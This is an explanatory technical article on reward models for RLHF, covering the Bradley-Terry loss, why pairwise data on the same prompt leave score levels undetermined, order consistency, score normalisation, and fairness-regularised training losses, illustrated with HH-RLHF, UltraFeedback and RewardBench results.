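# Score distributions and consistency of reward models trained on human preference data

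## How pairwise choices become scores

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, called a score. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of responses, so that the response people prefer tends to get the higher score. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2026) divides RLHF into three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model, now called the policy, by sampling its responses and scoring them with the reward model.

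Developers ask raters to compare answers because comparing is easier than grading. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can often say with confidence which of two answers is more accurate or safer. A reward model trained on these comparisons produces numerical scores, although the raters gave none. The zero point of these scores is arbitrary, and researchers disagree about how the scores should be distributed.

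### From a choice to a loss

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how the AI company Anthropic collected its HH-RLHF dataset. A crowdworker chats with a language model. At each turn, the worker picks one of two candidate replies, and the conversation continues from there. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons. Each comparison becomes a preference pair, consisting of a prompt (here the whole conversation so far), a chosen response and a rejected response. Workers also reported how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest equally in training, regardless of strength.

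The network is usually a language model with a small change at the output. A language model turns a text into a sequence of vectors, called hidden states, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and normally uses them to predict the next token. In the default design that Lambert describes, a single linear layer maps the final hidden state at the last token to one number, the score. The last token is a natural choice because a left-to-right model has by then processed the prompt and the entire response.

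To train this network, developers need a rule that connects two scores to one human choice. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength *p*, and that item *i* beats item *j* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* / (*p<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>j</sub>*). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score *r*, and dividing top and bottom by the exponential of the chosen response's score, gives

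$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>c</sub>* the chosen response, *y<sub>r</sub>* the rejected one and σ the logistic function. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Training looks for the network weights that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

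$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the network gives the chosen response 4.0 and the rejected response 3.0. The margin is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a person would prefer the chosen response 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the margin would be −1, the predicted preference 27% and the loss 1.31. A tie gives a predicted preference of 50% and a loss of 0.69, while a margin of 3 gives 95% and 0.05. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Scores of 104 and 103 would give the same prediction and loss as 4 and 3, because both depend only on the margin.

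In each training step, the network scores both responses, the software computes the loss from the difference between the scores, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to raise the preferred response's score relative to the other's. Training usually lasts for one pass through the data because further passes tend to cause overfitting.

Probabilities such as the 73% are fairly accurate, at least on familiar data. Bai and colleagues sorted held-out comparisons by score margin and checked how often the crowdworker had preferred the higher-scoring response. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the results followed the logistic curve closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident, meaning that it was right somewhat more often than its margins implied. They also convert score differences to the Elo scale used in chess, with one point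 equal to about 174 Elo points.

### Level, offset and spread

None of this says what a score of 4.0 means by itself. The invented scores below separate the quantities that matter for that question.

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Predicted preference | Score level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: a dinner recipe for four | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 73% | 3.5 |
| B: how to pick a neighbour's lock | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 88% | −0.5 |
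| B again, with a prompt offset of +4 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 3.5 |

The score level is the model's average score for the responses to a prompt, or for a whole category of data. A prompt offset is a constant added to the scores of all responses to one prompt. In the last row, an offset of 4 raises prompt B to the level of prompt A without changing the margin or the predicted preference. The loss doesn't change either, because it depends only on margins.

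"Spread" can mean two things. Spread within a prompt is how widely the scores of its responses vary. Measured from lowest to highest, it is 1.0 for prompt A and 2.0 for prompt B. With only two responses, this is the size of the margin, but with sixteen it is a property of the whole set. Spread across the dataset is how widely all the scores vary. In the first two rows, they run from −1.5 to 4.0, a distance of 5.5. After the offset, they run from 2.5 to 4.5, a distance of 2.0.

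When every prompt has the same number of responses, the variance of all scores equals the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' levels. For the first two rows, that is 0.625 + 4.0 = 4.625. So about 86% of the variance in this small example comes from the difference in level between the recipe and the lock, which the training loss ignores. A histogram of a reward model's scores over a whole dataset combines both parts, so a reader cannot tell from the histogram alone how much of its width comes from each.

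The rejected recipe in the table, at 3.0, also outscores the chosen answer about the lock, at 0.5. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) opens with two prompts in which this happens. The reward model ranks each pair of answers correctly, but a policy trained to maximize the score would get more reward for a bad answer to one prompt than for a good answer to the other.

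### The datasets and who labelled them

HH-RLHF has two parts, and crowdworkers did a different task for each. For the helpful part, they asked the model for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour (red teaming) and picked the *more harmful* reply, so the reply they picked is the rejected one in the preference pair. About 80% of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, and the rest came from the freelance site Upwork. Bai and colleagues largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

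The two parts also differ in the source of their text. The helpful part holds roughly 118,000 comparisons, of which 44,000 involve the project's initial model. The other 74,000 involve later systems, which already used reward models to select or train their replies. Of the 44,000 harmless comparisons, 42,000 involve the initial model. Workers also steered helpful conversations toward better replies and red-teaming conversations toward worse ones. Bai and colleagues came to see this as a mistake for training and advised others against it. Because the steering differed, a gap in score level between the helpful and harmless parts could arise because the reward model favours a type of request or because the replies in one part are better.

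The preference labels in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) come from a model rather than from people. The dataset contains 63,967 instructions from six public datasets, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, judging all four answers together to keep its standards consistent. Averaging the four ratings gives each answer an overall grade, and comparing grades gives 340,025 preference pairs. (Four answers allow six pairs per instruction, or about 384,000 pairs; ties presumably account for the difference.) Although GPT-4 gave numerical ratings, a reward model trained on the pairs learns only from which answer had the higher grade, not from the grades themselves.

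UltraFeedback uses GPT-4's labels in place of human ones. On 400 comparisons, Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with individual human annotators 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the three annotators, all students, agreed with each other (55 to 58%). Guessing among win, tie and loss would give 33%. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone picked the human-preferred response in 66.8% of cases, averaged over four human-labelled test sets. The dataset contains no deliberate safety material, unlike HH-RLHF, which has a harmlessness subset.

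RewardBench is a test and not a training set. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, built it because annotator disagreement caps accuracy on the older human-labelled test sets at somewhere between 60 and 70%. They wanted pairs with a checkable reason why one response is better, so the labels mostly follow from how they assembled each pair, and people then verified them. The core of the benchmark has four sections:

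- Chat (358 pairs) mostly sets answers from strong models against answers from weak ones.
- Chat Hard (456) contains trick comparisons, for instance a polished answer to a slightly different question from the one in the prompt.
- Safety (740) rewards refusals of dangerous or offensive requests, but includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words in them, where the model should answer.
- Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct program code with buggy code, and reference solutions to mathematics problems with faulty ones.

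A reward model ranks a pair correctly if it scores the chosen response higher, and its result is the percentage of pairs it ranks correctly, with 50% expected from guessing. Only the sign of the margin counts, so adding a different offset to each prompt's scores or multiplying all scores by ten would not change the result. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of the recycled prompts with new ones from people and is harder, with accuracy about 20 points lower on average, but it kept accuracy as the measure. Two reward models can therefore tie on either benchmark even if their score distributions are very different.

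### What the scores are for, and how they ought to look

The simplest way to use a trained reward model is best-of-n, which means sampling n responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Cui and colleagues tried this with UltraLM-13B, an open language model, and a reward model trained on UltraFeedback and three human-labelled datasets. UltraLM's win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 76.5% with one sample to 84.6% with the better of two and 91.5% with the best of sixteen. Developers can also filter data, keeping high-scoring responses as examples for training the policy further. Filtering a whole dataset with one cut-off compares scores across prompts, whereas best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, and training uses their scores as rewards to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually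 with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Reinforcement learning raised UltraLM's average win rate on three chat benchmarks from 52.9% to 69.7%.

Lambert and colleagues examined reward models' score distributions as well as their accuracies. Across the RewardBench data, few of the models had a bell-shaped score distribution, fewer had scores centred on zero, and none had both. The researchers left it to later work to determine which distribution would be best for reinforcement learning.

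One view is that only score differences within a prompt have meaning, so the level of the scores is an arbitrary result of training and needs no correction. Ouyang and colleagues argue that a reward model treats data unfairly when its scores follow different distributions for different kinds of data, and that the training loss should include a term that penalizes this. Others argue that the Bradley-Terry loss itself gives scores the wrong spread. A fourth view is that no amount of pairwise data can make scores comparable between prompts, because that requires absolute judgements of single responses.

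These views differ on two questions. The first is whether reward models agree on the rewards when they learn from different data, or when developers repeat the training on the same data. The second is whether the level and spread of the scores change the final policy.

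## The view that only differences within a prompt have meaning

Every preference pair in HH-RLHF compares two responses to the same prompt, as does every pair developers derive from GPT-4's grades in UltraFeedback. A rater who picks the better of two dinner recipes expresses no opinion on whether either is better than an answer about picking a lock. So on this view, the level of a reward model's scores means nothing, whether for one prompt or a whole category. If recipes score 4 points higher than answers about locks, the gap is a by-product of training, and developers can shift the scores to a convenient level or leave them alone.

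### Why the data cannot fix score levels

The argument rests on a short proof. Take any reward model *r* and build a second one by adding an offset *c*(*x*), which may differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for all responses to one prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

For every preference pair, the offset cancels from the margin:

$$r'(x,y_c) - r'(x,y_r) = r(x,y_c) + c(x) - r(x,y_r) - c(x) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

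The Bradley-Terry likelihood of a dataset is the product of σ(margin) over all its pairs. Adding *c* to the scores changes no margin, so the likelihood and the loss stay the same. Because *c* can be any function of the prompt, a developer could raise the scores for every cooking prompt by 100 and lower those for every chemistry prompt by 50, and the model would fit the data exactly as well as before.

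Conversely, if two reward models predict the same preference probability for every pair of responses to a prompt, their scores for that prompt can differ only by a constant. This is because the logistic function is strictly increasing, so equal probabilities imply equal margins. Even unlimited same-prompt comparisons would determine everything about a prompt's scores except the offset.

Ordinary Bradley-Terry models have a milder form of this problem. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) addresses it by requiring the scores of all items to sum to zero. One such constraint is enough when comparisons link all the items, directly or through other items. Same-prompt comparisons never link two prompts, so a reward model would need a separate constraint for each prompt. For UltraFeedback, that means 63,967 constraints, one per instruction.

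Common variants of the loss also depend only on score differences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper on the method, raters picked the best of four continuations of a text. The loss uses the exponential of the chosen score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. Adding the same offset to all four scores multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the offset cancels. Lambert describes a variant from Meta's Llama 2 that subtracts an extra amount from the score difference when raters reported a strong preference. This uses more of the raters' information, but the loss still depends on the scores only through their difference.

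An advantage of the cancellation is that it also removes any bias a rater applies equally to both responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that each response has a fixed true value, that a rater perceives this value plus a personal bias, and that the rater picks the response with the higher perceived value. The formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution. A rater who loves cooking may overrate both recipes by the same amount, which would raise their grades on an absolute scale but doesn't affect the choice between them.

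Giving up absolute grades also seems to cost little. In tests on synthetic tasks, Ziegler and colleagues found comparisons almost as useful.

This view implies that a single score, such as 4.0, is not a probability that the response is correct. Best-of-n can use the raw scores, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises developers who need calibrated confidence, for instance to block unsafe answers, to add a separate layer that converts scores into probabilities.

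### Why trained networks have levels anyway

A network cannot set each score separately, so trained reward models do not give each prompt a random level, even if the data leave every offset free.

If a model stored one adjustable number per response, gradient descent would raise the chosen number and lower the rejected one by the same amount for each pair, so their average would never change. Such a model would also be useless, because it would have no score for a new response. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which 130 language models had played more than 1.7 million matches, or over 26,000 each on average. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison. Developers can learn from such sparse data only by using a network that scores all responses from shared features.

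A reward model can learn different score levels for different prompts because it applies the same weights to all of them. With the usual linear output layer, the score is *w*·*h*(*x*,*y*) + *b*, where *h* is the final hidden state, *w* a list of weights and *b* a constant. Training changes *w* but not *b*, which cancels from every margin. Suppose raters like detailed answers, and training settles on a weight of 2 for a feature that measures detail. Two answers to a programming question have 0.8 and 0.6 of this feature, and two replies to small talk have 0.3 and 0.1. The feature contributes a margin of 0.4 to each pair, but it adds an average of 1.4 to the programming scores and 0.4 to the small talk scores. No rater compared programming with small talk, but the programming answers score higher because as a group they have more detail, which raters preferred when comparing answers to the same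 prompt.

The starting model also contributes to score differences between categories of text. Ziegler and colleagues initialised the output layer as a random linear function of the language model's final embedding. Texts from different categories have different embeddings, so the random weights give the categories different average scores before training begins. Training can change this gap as a side effect of improving the margins, but the loss has no term that would remove it.

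Whether a prompt's score level has meaning depends on its cause. A level left over from random weights is arbitrary, but one that comes from learned features is an extrapolation that could be right. For example, a network that has learned within prompts that factual errors are bad will give a low level to a prompt for which every available answer is wrong. The proof shows only that same-prompt data cannot confirm or refute the extrapolation.

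Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward is a smooth function of fixed embeddings and the network is large enough, the predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. They conclude that the learned reward approaches the true one up to an additive constant. But their bound is on the average error over pairs like those in the training data. If each training pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, the theorem covers only differences within prompts, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

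### Order consistency, and a classifier in place of the loss

Sun and colleagues also ask whether reward models need the Bradley-Terry loss at all. A developer who wants the best response needs a correct ranking, they argue, and can do without accurate preference probabilities. They call the requirement order consistency. For any two distinct prompt-response pairs, with true reward *r* and learned reward *r̂*,

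$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0.$$

The product is positive when both differences have the same sign, so the learned reward must put every pair in the true order. Equivalently, the learned reward must be a strictly increasing transformation of the true one. Under this definition, squaring positive scores or taking their logarithms is harmless, even though it changes the spread and the predicted probabilities. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) keep this definition in the peer-reviewed version of the work, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*.

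The definition is stricter than the within-prompt view. The prompts *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> may differ, so a reward model that ranks all recipes correctly and all answers about locks correctly can still fail to meet the definition by placing the two groups in the wrong order. Best-of-n would work just as well with only a correct order within each prompt, which is all that same-prompt comparisons can support. Reinforcement learning also depends on the scale of the scores. Ziegler and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts from the starting model, and doubling all scores would halve the relative weight of that penalty without changing any ranking.

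Because nobody observes the true reward, Sun and colleagues measure agreement with the raters' labels and prove that, under demanding conditions, high agreement implies a mostly correct order. In one setting that satisfies the theorem, the model must match 99.75% of the labels and the raters must be right at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. The theorem then guarantees a correct order for roughly 75% of pairs. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed with each other far less often than raters that accurate would, so the theorem gives little assurance about real preference data, and the case for order consistency has to come from experiments.

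The alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss is an ordinary classifier. Training splits each preference pair into two independent examples, with the chosen response labeled "won" and the rejected one "lost", and the classifier learns to predict the label from the prompt and response alone. Its output before conversion to a probability is the score. If the classifier labels both responses correctly, it also orders the pair correctly, so the chance of a wrong order is at most the sum of the two chances of a wrong label. In effect, the classifier estimates how likely a response is to beat a random opponent, which is higher for better responses.

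Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, the classifier's loss depends on the prompt offset. The recipe pair from the earlier table, with scores of 4.0 and 3.0, has a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.31 at any offset. As a classifier, the same model would assign high winning probabilities to both recipes, and its combined loss would be 3.07. Lowering both scores by 3.5 reduces that loss to 0.95. Every same-prompt pair contains one winner and one loser, so the average winning probability is 50% for every prompt, whether its responses are all excellent or all terrible. A classifier that fits such data well will have similar score levels across prompts because of how the developers built the pairs, not because the responses are similar in quality.

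Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs. They took prompts from the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF and generated responses with six language models (two sizes of Google's Gemma and one of Meta's Llama 3, each with and without extra fine-tuning). They simulated human raters with existing open-source reward models, which they call golden reward models. The simulated raters made more mistakes when two responses had similar golden scores. The learned reward models were small networks or decision trees that read fixed embeddings from Gemma 2B. To test them, Sun and colleagues sampled 500 responses to each test prompt, kept the one with the highest learned score and recorded how much its golden score improved over the base model's.

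The classifiers generally outperformed the Bradley-Terry models, most clearly when labels were noisy, and did so as the number of labels varied from 5,000 to 40,000. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The tested error rates ran from 5% to 38%, and human preference data lies toward the noisy end of that range if disagreement between people is a guide to error. That favours the classifiers, although a result for small networks on fixed embeddings may not carry over to reward models in which the whole language model is trainable.

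The experiments support the claim that accurate preference probabilities are unnecessary for best-of-n. They don't test score levels, because adding the same constant to the scores of all 500 responses to a prompt doesn't change which one is picked.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

The offset proof depends on both responses sharing a prompt. If a rater compares *y*<sub>1</sub>, a response to prompt *x*<sub>1</sub>, with *y*<sub>2</sub>, a response to prompt *x*<sub>2</sub>, the margin contains *c*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) − *c*(*x*<sub>2</sub>), which is zero only if the two offsets are equal. If such comparisons link all the prompts, only one constant remains free for the whole dataset. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt, and they argue that mixing prompts produces better labels.

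Sun and colleagues argue that comparisons across prompts are easier to label correctly. Two responses that one language model gives to the same prompt are often similar in quality, and raters make more mistakes on close calls. Suppose the true values of a prompt's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and a rater picks correctly with probability σ(*β*Δ), where Δ is the difference in true value and *β* is the rater's skill. Raters then label 67.5% of pairs correctly when *βs* is 1 and 77.8% when it is 2. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in value, because the average value also varies between prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that, for symmetric single-peaked distributions and a broad class of raters, comparisons across prompts yield at least as many correct labels on average as comparisons within a prompt.

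In the experiments, labels on random pairs across prompts produced better reward models than the same number of labels on same-prompt pairs. To find out why, Sun and colleagues ranked ten responses to each prompt by golden score. When they paired the two middle responses, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparisons across prompts helped a great deal. When they paired the best response with the worst, comparisons across prompts helped less. Randomly chosen same-prompt pairs had score differences about as small as those of the middle pairs, so pairs from ordinary data collection probably lack contrast too.

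This is good evidence that comparisons across prompts can teach a model to rank responses within a prompt, but weak evidence that they give correct levels. The simulated rater was a reward model, which scores every response on one scale whether or not that scale makes sense between prompts. A person would have to decide whether a decent recipe is better than an excellent answer about locks. The theory assumes that this question has an answer and that it is no harder than a same-prompt choice with an equal difference in value. Comparisons across prompts would also take longer, because each label requires reading two prompts. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four continuations at a time partly to spread the time spent reading the prompt over several continuations.

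Two parts of the theory are also in tension. The convergence theorem implies that developers should compare responses of similar value, because when responses are very unequal, the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1 and a tiny error in it corresponds to a large error in the score difference. But the argument about label quality favours comparing unequal responses. Which consideration matters more may depend on whether the developer wants a correct ranking or accurate score differences.

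### Shifting and rescaling after training

If levels are arbitrary, developers can set them after training to suit the next step. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole prompt distribution, using continuations from the starting language model. They said this was to keep the scale consistent across training. When they collected new labels during reinforcement learning, they retrained the reward model 19 times, each time from a new random output layer. Without normalisation, each retraining could have changed the zero point and scale of the policy's rewards.

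OpenAI's follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), also compared responses to the same prompt, here summaries of one Reddit post, and used the reward model's raw output as the reward for reinforcement learning. By 2023, normalisation was common enough that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, described it as a feature of earlier work that lowers the variance of the reward. The description is ambiguous because it gives the average over prompts and responses as zero, which is one global shift, but adds "for all *x*", which suggests a separate shift for every prompt. Ziegler and colleagues describe a single mean and variance.

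A later version recomputes the normalisation during reinforcement learning. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) calculates the mean *μ̂* and standard deviation *σ̂* of the rewards for each batch of responses from the current policy, then replaces each reward *r* with (*r* − *μ̂*)/*σ̂*. The paper gives the reason that adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change their order but can make the training updates noisier. Because each reward is measured against its batch's mean, the average normalised reward stays at zero even while the policy improves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends reward centering, which it defines as subtracting a running mean, though this doesn't show what any particular developer does.

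The recipe and lock scores from the earlier table show what the different operations do.

| Treatment | Recipe: chosen, rejected | Lock: chosen, rejected | Gap between levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.0, 3.0 | 0.5, −1.5 | 4.0 |
| Subtract the overall mean (1.5) | 2.5, 1.5 | −1.0, −3.0 | 4.0 |
| Then divide by the overall standard deviation (2.15) | 1.16, 0.70 | −0.46, −1.39 | 1.86 |
| Subtract each prompt's own mean instead | 0.5, −0.5 | 1.0, −1.0 | 0 |

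A global shift changes both prompts' scores by the same amount and leaves the gap at 4.0. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the gap and the margins by the same factor, so the gap is still four times the recipe margin. Neither operation can remove a difference between categories, such as the one Ouyang and colleagues report between helpful and harmless data.

Subtracting each prompt's mean score removes this difference in level between prompts, along with every other. The chosen answer about the lock now scores higher than the chosen recipe because its margin is larger. Sixteen excellent responses to one prompt and sixteen useless responses to another both average zero, so a developer who filters training data with a single cut-off will keep responses to both prompts. The method also needs several responses per prompt, since a lone response always gets a centred score of zero. Someone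 who strictly holds the within-prompt view will accept all this, because on that view the discarded levels contained no information. Subtracting the mean loses information only if some of the network's extrapolation between prompts was right.

A compromise is to subtract each category's mean score, which removes the average difference between categories but keeps the differences among prompts within each one. The developer must then choose the categories and assume that their responses are equally good on average. That assumption is doubtful for HH-RLHF, because workers steered the two kinds of conversation so differently.

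## The view that uneven score distributions are unfair and should be corrected in training

Subtracting each category's average score after training requires someone to choose the categories. Ouyang and colleagues, from Renmin University of China and the video company Kuaishou, propose a training loss meant to even out the scores without a list of categories. The word "fairness" comes from research on dividing resources, and here it describes the scores, not the treatment of people. They treat several known biases as unfairness in this sense, including length bias (between long and short texts), category bias (between types of data, such as helpful and harmless) and social bias (between groups, such as women and men). Earlier methods dealt with one bias at a time, for instance by penalising length.

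Their main example is a reward model trained on HH-RLHF with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. They report the average scores in the first two columns below, and the other two columns are calculated from those scores.

| Part of HH-RLHF | Chosen | Rejected | Mean margin | Score level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | −1.39 | −2.26 | 0.87 | −1.83 |
| Harmless | −4.15 | −5.23 | 1.08 | −4.69 |

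In both parts, the chosen replies score higher on average than the rejected ones. But the average rejected reply in the helpful part scores 1.9 points higher than the average chosen reply in the harmless part, roughly twice a typical margin. Ouyang and colleagues expect a policy trained on such scores to become more helpful and neglect harmlessness.

### Scores as a resource to divide

In a resource allocation problem, a planner divides a limited quantity among *n* recipients, giving *a<sub>i</sub>* to recipient *i*. The planner maximises the usefulness *U*(**a**) of the whole allocation while keeping a fairness measure *F*(**a**) above some threshold. Ouyang and colleagues treat rewards as the resource. They drop the cap on the total because scores have no upper limit, and they replace the threshold with a fairness term in the objective.

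They ask for three properties in *F*. It should be continuous, so that a small change in the allocation changes it only a little. It should be homogeneous of degree zero, meaning that multiplying every amount by the same positive number leaves it unchanged (1 and 2 are as fair as 10 and 20). And with two recipients, it should rise as their shares approach each other. A family of measures that Tian Lan and colleagues published in 2010, in work on computer networks, has all three. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is recipient *i*'s share of the total, the formula is

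$$f_\tau = \operatorname{sign}(1-\tau)\,\Big(s_1^{1-\tau} + s_2^{1-\tau} + \dots + s_n^{1-\tau}\Big)^{1/\tau}.$$

The constant τ picks out one member of the family. For τ below 1, the value works as an effective number of recipients: it is *n* when all *n* get the same amount and 1 when a single recipient gets everything. The main experiments use τ = −1, for which

$$f_{-1}(\mathbf{a}) = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2} = n \cdot J(\mathbf{a}).$$

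*J* is Jain's index. Raj Jain and co-workers introduced it in 1984, in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, to measure how evenly a shared computer system serves its users. The index ranges from 1/*n* to 1. *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* (2017) notes that Jain's index belongs to the only family of measures that satisfies a reasonable set of axioms for fairness. For amounts of 1 and 2, the effective number is 9/5 = 1.8 and Jain's index is 0.9.

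The choice that matters most is what to put in for *a<sub>i</sub>*. Ouyang and colleagues introduce the recipients as kinds of data, such as helpful and harmless. In the loss, however, each recipient is a single preference pair, and the amount it receives is its margin. Usefulness is the average of log σ(*a<sub>i</sub>*), which is the Bradley-Terry loss with the sign reversed. This gives two training losses:

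$$\mathcal{L}_{FR} = \mathcal{L}_{BT} - \alpha F(\mathbf{a}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{FC} = \mathcal{L}_{BT} \cdot F(\mathbf{a})^{\gamma}$$

Fairness regularisation (FR) adds the fairness measure to the objective, and the fairness coefficient (FC) multiplies the objective by it. The constants α and γ set the strength of the fairness term. Ouyang and colleagues typically use α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5.

Both losses also work with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the policy's probabilities as an implicit score instead of training a separate reward model. For a response *y* to a prompt *x*, the score is β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)), where π is the policy, π<sub>ref</sub> is the model it started from, and β is a constant (0.1 in these experiments). The score is positive if the response has become more likely during training. The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on the difference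 between the implicit scores of the chosen and rejected responses, so Ouyang and colleagues can use that difference as *a<sub>i</sub>* and leave the rest unchanged.

### What happened to the reward models

Ouyang and colleagues started from two models: LLaMA3-SFT, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 from another research group, and Qwen2.5-SFT, which they fine-tuned from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained each reward model with the Bradley-Terry, FR or FC loss, for one pass through the HH-RLHF training data in batches of 256 pairs.

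The evidence on distributions consists of density plots. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the curves for helpful and harmless data are visibly apart, as are the curves for the chat and safety parts of RewardBench, which none of the models were trained on. The curves are closer together with FR and FC. The plots for HH-RLHF texts of under 50 tokens and of 300 tokens or more show the same pattern. The last plots use CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. The Bradley-Terry model tended to give the more stereotypical sentences higher scores, and the difference was smaller for the FR and FC models.

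Accuracy barely moved, as the percentages of correctly ranked pairs show:

| Test data | Bradley-Terry | FR | FC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench: Chat | 93.02 | 94.41 | 94.41 |
| RewardBench: Chat Hard | 57.02 | 57.02 | 53.29 |
| RewardBench: Reasoning | 84.98 | 83.86 | 85.53 |
| RewardBench: Safety | 77.43 | 78.24 | 76.76 |
| RewardBench average | 78.11 | 78.38 | 77.50 |
| HH-RLHF: helpful | 74.38 | 73.49 | 74.30 |
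| HH-RLHF: harmless | 73.23 | 73.62 | 73.62 |
| HH-RLHF average | 73.81 | 73.55 | 73.96 |

The gain of 1.4 points on Chat is 5 of its 358 pairs. The largest change is FC's loss of 3.7 points on Chat Hard, or 17 of 456 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that fairness does not reduce accuracy. This is a reasonable reading of the averages, but the loss on Chat Hard is a reason for some caution about FC.

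Ouyang and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-n sampling. LLaMA3-SFT generated up to 64 responses per prompt, and each reward model picked one. They graded the picks with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether an answer beats a reference answer. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The FR and FC models picked better responses than the Bradley-Terry model at the same number of samples. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the fairer score distribution. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding the same offset to every response's score for a prompt doesn't change which response best-of-n picks. If the gain is real, the new losses must have changed the ranking of responses within prompts.

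### What happened to the policies

For the DPO experiments, Ouyang and colleagues trained on SHP, a dataset of human preferences from Stanford, and on a version of UltraFeedback with one response pair per prompt. The comparison includes R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO, and KTO, which learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable. MT-Bench is a second benchmark in which a language model judges the responses, here on a scale with a maximum of 10.

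| Method | Llama 3: length-controlled win rate | Win rate | MT-Bench | Qwen2.5: length-controlled win rate | Win rate | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 14.34 | 8.17 | 5.93 | 13.47 | 8.11 | 5.69 |
| R-DPO | 20.87 | 11.16 | 6.48 | 19.95 | 10.15 | 7.05 |
| KTO | 19.44 | 16.64 | 6.64 | 17.81 | 14.39 | 6.72 |
| DPO | 16.71 | 14.23 | 6.46 | 18.93 | 13.18 | 6.59 |
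| DPO with FR | 20.48 | 15.74 | 6.70 | 21.05 | 15.25 | 7.24 |
| DPO with FC | 21.10 | 16.96 | 6.58 | 19.72 | 14.53 | 7.00 |

FR and FC beat plain DPO in all twelve comparisons, but their results against the other baselines are mixed. R-DPO beats FR on the length-controlled win rate with Llama 3 and beats FC with Qwen2.5, and KTO has a higher plain win rate than FR with Llama 3. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a single win rate near 15% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The consistent advantage over DPO is therefore more convincing than any single smaller difference. The FR and FC policies also outperformed the DPO policy with shorter answers, which Ouyang and colleagues take as a sign of less length bias.

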